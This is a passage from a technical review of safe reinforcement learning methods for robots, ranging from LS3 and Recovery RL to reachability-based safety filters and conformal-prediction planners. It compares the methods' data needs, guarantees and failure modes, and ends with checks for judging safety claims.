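Removing the safe set lowered the success rate on all three simulated tasks, most of all on pushing, where it fell from 64.8% to 36.6%. The rate of constraint violations rose from 10.2% to 24.7% on the reaching task. On pushing, where the robot had to keep the blocks on the table, it rose only from 10.7% to 12.2%, which is within the statistical uncertainty.

Without the recursive label, LS3 performed about the same on navigation, learned much more slowly on reaching and did much worse on pushing. The small effect on navigation makes sense because the recursion changes few decisions when γ is 0.3. The recursion helped on reaching even though γ was also 0.3 there. One difference is that the threshold for reaching started at 0.5, so three reductions were enough to admit a state one step from a successful path.

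Wilcox and colleagues varied the planning horizon on the pushing task. With a horizon of 1, the next state has to be in the safe set. The robot learned quickly but soon stopped improving because it could not leave that set. With a long horizon, it could plan a wide detour, but errors in the dynamics model made its predicted return to the safe set unreliable. A horizon of 3 worked best.

The starting threshold involved a similar compromise. The robot could not complete the task after the initial training if the threshold was too low, and it performed worse if the threshold was too high because the planner steered toward places where the classifier's score had a misleading peak.

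### When failures shrink the safe set

LS3 uses failed runs as negative examples, so its safe set can shrink during practice, whereas in SAVED a failed run leaves the safe set unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studied the effect of starting a learner of this kind with few demonstrations.

The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks with camera images. In the simplest, a point robot that controlled its velocity had to get around a block, and it never learned to reach the goal with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In the second, the robot had to pass through a narrow channel, and learning failed with fewer than 50. The third was like the first, except that the robot controlled its acceleration, and no number of demonstrations produced reliable learning. This may also be because the robot received single images, which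 do not show its velocity.

Quessy and colleagues trace the failures to a feedback loop. A robot with few demonstrations often misses the goal. Its failed runs enter the training data, which shrinks the safe set and the value function. The robot then explores less and fails more. After 50 updates, the safe set in the simplest task had almost vanished, and the robot stayed at its starting position. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because it would admit more plans without identifying which ones led toward the goal.

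A simplified calculation shows how strongly γ affects the collapse. Suppose the robot hardly moves, so that each state has the same score p as the next, and a fraction q of the records from that area belong to successful runs. The average label is then q + (1 − q)γp, and setting this equal to p gives

p = q / (1 − (1 − q)γ).

If q is 0.2, the score is about 0.26 when γ is 0.3 and about 0.71 when γ is 0.9. Quessy and colleagues set γ to 0.3. A higher value might have slowed the collapse, but it would also have made the classifier slower to recognize an area from which the robot really cannot succeed.

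Their own remedy, "optimistic forgetting", removes recent failures from the data. After every 25 runs, the learner checks its average performance and discards those runs if the average is below a set level. With forgetting, the robot learned the simplest task from as few as 25 demonstrations, and learned to reach the goal in the acceleration task from 125. The results measure how quickly the robot reached the goal but not how often it hit the block. Forgetting might make collisions more likely, because the discarded runs can include evidence of where collisions happen.

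#### Do the two studies conflict?

LS3's own navigation test used only 50 successful and 50 violating runs, and the robot succeeded in 98.8% of its training runs. The set-up was almost the same as in the simplest task of the later study. In both, the demonstrations headed for one point for 20 steps, another for about 40, and then the goal, while the violating runs wandered for 15 steps before heading for the block. Both also used the same planning horizon, starting threshold, γ and search settings.

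It is not clear whether the figure of 125 includes violating runs. In another experiment, Quessy and colleagues describe a set of 200 demonstrations as half goal-reaching and half violating. If 125 is also a combined total, LS3's 100 runs are slightly fewer. If it counts only goal-reaching runs, LS3 succeeded with fewer than half as many. Either way, the studies disagree about how much data the method needs.

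Their explanations of the failure are compatible. At a success rate of 98.8%, 250 training runs include about three failures, too few to shrink the safe set much. A robot that is somewhat less reliable at first adds more failures and can enter the loop. Small differences between the two implementations could therefore lead to opposite outcomes. One known difference is that Quessy and colleagues' procedure retrains the models after every run, whereas LS3 retrains them after every ten. The figure of 125 is best read as a result for one implementation, not as a general minimum for LS3.

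#### Generating the data automatically

Quessy and colleagues also tried to avoid hand-written demonstrations. They trained a model-free learner to develop four distinct behaviors, then sorted the resulting runs into those that reached the goal and those that hit the block. They used 200 of these runs to train the safe-set learner on the simplest task, with measured positions instead of images.

The robot took longer to learn from this data than from hand-written demonstrations, probably because the generated runs reached the goal but did not reliably stop there. Their greater variety did, however, make the safe set larger after 50 practice runs.

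The procedure still needed user guidance, including a target based on distance to the goal, a penalty for hitting the block and a bonus for finishing. It also took 4 million steps of unrestricted exploration, which is practical in a simulator but not on a robot that can break. In the acceleration task, it did not find useful goal-reaching behavior in a reasonable time.

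## Choosing among safe learning methods

SAVED and LS3 suit someone who has recordings of successful runs and wants the robot to do the same task faster. Other users have different resources, such as a log of accidents, a human supervisor, or an accurate model of the robot. Thananjeyan divides the lab's safe learning methods by whether the robot learns from previous successes, previous failures, or uncertainty about its own policy (the rule it uses to choose actions). All the methods give the robot a backup plan for risky states, but they define "safe" differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

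### Learning from failures

Recovery RL trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to avoid constraint violations. When a learned safety critic estimates that the risk of a future violation exceeds the user's limit, the recovery policy takes over from the task policy.

This safe set is much larger than SAVED's, because it includes states from which the robot has never finished the task. However, the critic needs examples of violations before it can predict them. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, looked for those examples in recordings of similar robots that move differently. If a leg motor fails, for instance, a fall is still a fall, but different movements now lead to one. Their method has three phases:

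1. Train the critic on recordings from several environments. The training procedure, called meta-learning, looks for network weights that a few updates on new data can turn into an accurate critic.
2. Update the critic on a small dataset from the new environment, and train a recovery policy on the same data.
3. Learn the task there with Recovery RL, and keep updating both.

The tests were all simulated. They covered two navigation tasks, balancing a pole on a cart when the pole was longer than any in the training data, and two legged robots, each with an unpowered joint. MESA cut violations by up to half while doing the tasks about as well as the alternatives. The advantage was clearest on the legged robots. In navigation, a critic trained on pooled data from all the environments did nearly as well, perhaps because the changes in dynamics barely affected which movements were safe.

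These counts leave out violations in the recordings. For one of the legged robots, the dataset from the new environment contained 40,000 time steps, including about 2,400 violations. The four training datasets averaged about 14,000 violations each. Runs continued after a violation, so a single fall may account for many of these steps. In a later test, a quarter of the new data was enough, but performance dropped with an eighth. Luo and colleagues suggest accident logs from earlier deployments as a source. MESA makes much more sense for someone who already has such logs than for someone who would have to break robots to create them.

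### Asking a person to take over

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) treats a state as safe if the robot would do roughly what a human supervisor would do there. When a classifier predicts that their actions would differ by more than a set threshold, the robot hands control to the supervisor. The system then compares the supervisor's actions with those the robot proposes, and returns control only when the difference falls below a stricter threshold. The gap between the thresholds stops control from switching back and forth. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot sees corrections from a wider range of states.

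The aim is to save the supervisor's time, which Hoque and colleagues measure as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of human actions),

where L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20L + 20. Two interventions of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20. If L is 30, the totals are 620 and 140.

On three simulated tasks, with a trained RL agent as the supervisor, LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than its predecessor, SafeDAgger. It achieved the same reduction and a 60% higher success rate when a physical robot handled fabric. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, however, it needed more supervisor actions than SafeDAgger, so it saves time there only if switching is slow. A related AUTOLAB method, *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), requests help based on how novel and how risky a state is, and accounts for a budget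 for human help.

Agreement with a supervisor is an indirect measure of safety. The robot and the supervisor may choose different routes that are both harmless, or the robot may confidently predict agreement just before a collision. LazyDAgger also assumes that the task can pause while the supervisor takes over, which is reasonable for folding cloth but not for a moving car.

### Putting a price on violations

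Outside AUTOLAB, a common approach is to build safety into the quantity that the robot maximizes. The simplest version subtracts a fixed penalty for every violation. Constrained optimization instead maximizes expected reward subject to a limit ε on expected risk. A standard way to solve this is to maximize

reward − λ × (risk − ε),

raising the weight λ while the risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below.

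A fixed penalty for unsafe behavior lets the robot trade safety for performance at a set rate. If a collision loses 50 points and a shortcut gains 5, the shortcut is worth taking even with an 8% chance of collision, because the expected penalty is only 4 points. Constrained optimization lets the user specify the acceptable risk instead of guessing the right penalty, but it still limits only the average risk.

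Neither version needs demonstrations or a dynamics model, so both work well in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. On a physical robot, the learner has to violate the constraints before the penalty can influence it, as happened in the knot-tying experiment.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter leaves the task to another controller and intervenes only when an action would make failure unavoidable. One way to build it is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which starts from a set of failure states and works backward to find every state from which the robot will fail whatever it does. For each state s, it computes

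V(s) = the smaller of m(s) and the highest V(next state) that any action can achieve.

Here m(s) is a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and is negative in a failure state. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. Suppose a car is 2 meters from a wall and needs 3 meters to stop. Its current margin is +2, but V is −1, because the car would go 1 meter too far even with full braking. The filter has to act before V becomes negative, by replacing the proposed action with the one that keeps V highest.

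Akametalu's *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2018) describes reachability as an effective way to certify safety when a model is available, and uncertainty about the system as a major obstacle. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey by Brunke and colleagues, describes the same trade-off between control theory, which obtains guarantees from a given model, and reinforcement learning, which adapts more easily but usually gives up formal guarantees.

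Many robot arms do have good models. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) added a safety layer to Octo, a general-purpose policy trained on many robot tasks. The layer requires the robot's state, its dynamics and constraints written as smooth functions, and it converts each proposed action into one that satisfies the constraints. In a test on a physical air-hockey robot, the policy with the layer stayed within its constraints at every stage of fine-tuning. Without the layer, it violated them heavily, and the violations grew with further training even though the demonstrations were safe. A user who can write down the constraints for a well-understood arm should probably consider such a layer before learning a safe set.

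### Filtering from camera images

A failure such as spilling a bag of candy is much harder to express as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compute a reachability filter inside a world model, a network that encodes images and predicts how the codes change with each action. They train the world model on recorded runs, including failures, and train a classifier to detect failure from the codes. An RL algorithm then estimates V by trial and error inside the world model, which avoids further accidents on the real robot.

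The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a task for which the correct answer could be calculated. The image-based filter classified about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe. Its backup policy avoided a crash from 240 of 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable, compared with 246 for a filter that had access to the car's true position and dynamics.

The next task was to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over. The robot could touch and tilt the neighboring blocks, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. Each method had 50 attempts.

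| Method | Safe success | Violation | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Learned risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Learned risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter gave the best result, but the robot still knocked over a block in one in five attempts. The filter had only four fewer violations than the 0.1 risk limit. More strikingly, tightening the risk limit stopped most attempts from finishing.

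In the physical test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,000 random runs, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. A policy trained on bad lifting technique spilled candy in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four spills, a single Skittle fell out. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained policy, and it stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upward.

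The system worked on Skittles bags of other colors but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar, but the world model could not predict how their stiffer material would move. They state that the practical system has no formal assurance, because the world model, the failure classifier and the estimate of V can each introduce errors.

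### Completing the task or avoiding failure

AUTOLAB's safe set contains states from which the robot has already completed the task, while a reachability filter uses the set of states from which the robot could avoid failure forever. With exact dynamics, no noise and a goal where the robot can safely remain, every state in AUTOLAB's safe set is also in the reachability set, because the robot can avoid failure by finishing the task and staying at the goal. The reachability set also contains many other states. For example, an arm that has backed into a corner may be able to hold still there indefinitely, even if it has never reached the goal from that position.

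The larger safe set permits more exploration, and the same filter can be used for any task with the same kinds of failure. But a robot can satisfy the filter forever by doing nothing. AUTOLAB's rule keeps a route to the goal available, but it ties the safe set to that goal and to places near earlier successes.

SAVED's stored states come from real successes, whereas a reachability filter's boundary is a prediction about states that the robot may never have visited. The filter also cannot protect against a failure that its classifier does not recognize. Recovery RL's critic estimates risk under the current policy, so a state can look dangerous only because the policy handles it poorly.

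AUTOLAB's approach works best when a robot repeats one task and failures are expensive, especially with SAVED, which needs no recorded violations. A reachability filter works best when several tasks or operators share a workspace and the user either has a good model or can cheaply record the failures that matter, such as spilled candy rather than a broken surgical instrument.

### Methods for more specific needs

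#### A constraint that changes

An ordinary latent filter has to be retrained when the user adds a constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify one at run time with an image of the outcome to avoid. During training, the filter trains on random images from its dataset as possible constraints. A separate network learns how similar two scenes are in the respects that matter, such as where the objects lie. The user's labels determine how similar a scene must be to the constraint image to count as a failure.

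In a simulated driving task, AnySafe stayed safe from 92.4% of starting states where safety was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed constraint, so it gained flexibility without an obvious loss of safety. In tests based on 30 recorded sweeps of objects across a table by a physical arm, fewer than 2% of states came too close to the forbidden outcome. The share of sweeps with a violation could be higher.

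AnySafe chooses the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to find a bound that covers a specified fraction of new cases. The guarantee covers only how often the similarity measure recognizes a matching failure, not whether the robot avoids it. AnySafe also assumes that the constraint image resembles those in its training data.

#### A stated probability of safety

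Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use conformal prediction to bound the errors of a world model. Their planner, SLS², surrounds each predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain those errors, and requires the whole tube to avoid codes that a classifier marks as violations. By their theorem, the real path, expressed in codes, stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ.

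For a plan of T steps, the method allows each step an error probability of δ/T. With δ = 0.1 and T = 10, each step gets 1%, and a finite bound requires at least 99 held-out transitions. The theorem assumes that errors during operation are statistically interchangeable with errors on the held-out transitions. A planner that steers toward unusual states can violate this assumption, so SLS² also keeps the tube close to familiar data. A path inside the tube can still be unsafe if the classifier has mislabeled the scene.

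Nath and colleagues ran three simulated tasks with 35 random starts and goals each. SLS² satisfied the constraints in 100% of runs with a two-joint arm, 94% when moving a cube and 100% when moving a rope around an obstacle. A latent reachability filter scored 100%, 0% and 37%. On the rope task, the same planner with no constraints scored 54%, so the filter seems to have made violations more common. We therefore can't assume that the Skittles result will carry over to other tasks, although the filter's low scores may partly reflect how the group implemented it.

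SLS² took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds to plan each step, which is slow for a fast-moving robot. The physical rope experiment ran the planner without safety constraints, so all the safety results come from simulation.

#### Only demonstrations

In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) build a safe set without a dynamics model or examples of failure. They generate positions near the demonstrations, render what the robot's camera would see from each, and keep those where the goal is visible and looks familiar to the policy's vision network. A recovery controller adjusts the robot's actions to keep it inside this set.

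"Safe" here means the policy reaches its best attainable success rate. On a physical candy-sorting task, recovery raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to 86%. When the group changed the starting position and added distracting objects, the success rate was 84% with recovery and 42% without. These are useful gains in reliability, but the experiments did not count collisions or other violations.

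The guarantee assumes that the robot can follow any clear, straight path to the goal, that nothing new blocks its view, and that a policy will succeed if it can see and recognize the goal. The policy's 86% success rate contradicts the last assumption. The published rule for the recovery controller also appears to have a sign error. At the edge of the set, it permits only movements along the edge or outward, the reverse of what the proof requires.

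### Comparing the options

| Approach | What the user needs | What "safe" means | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVED, LS3 | Successful runs; LS3 also needs violations | The plan returns to where the task has succeeded | None with learned dynamics | Model error, or no progress beyond familiar routes |
| Recovery RL, MESA | Recorded violations | Predicted risk is below a limit | None | Critic misses an unfamiliar danger |
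| LazyDAgger | A person on call | Robot would act like the person | None | Late or missed request for help |
| Penalty or constrained optimization | Many trial runs | Violations are rare or costly on average | At best, a limit on average risk | Violations during training |
| Reachability with a known model | Dynamics and constraints | Failure is still avoidable | Holds if the model and calculation are correct | Wrong model, or too many state variables |
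| Latent filter, AnySafe | Varied image data with labels | Failure looks avoidable in the world model | None for the whole system | Objects that move in unfamiliar ways |
| SLS² | Image data, labeled violations and held-out runs | Predicted tube avoids violations | A probability, if its assumptions hold | Unfamiliar errors or a mislabeled scene |
| *To Do or Not to Do* | Demonstrations and a vision-based policy | Policy works at its best rate | Depends on strong assumptions about the task | A hazard unrelated to seeing the goal |

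Some checks apply to any claim that one of these methods is safe:

- **Violations over all of training.** A policy that is safe at the end may have had many collisions on the way.
- **Violations in the data collected beforehand.** The Skittles filter learned from 150 deliberate spills, which do not appear in its test results.
- **Task success alongside violations.** In MESA's tests on legged robots, one competing method generally satisfied the constraints because it made little progress.
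- **Number of runs.** If the runs are independent, 35 without a violation are still statistically compatible with a violation rate of up to about 8%.
- **What the guarantee covers.** A proof about a learned model applies to the physical robot only as far as the model's errors stay within the bounds the proof assumes.
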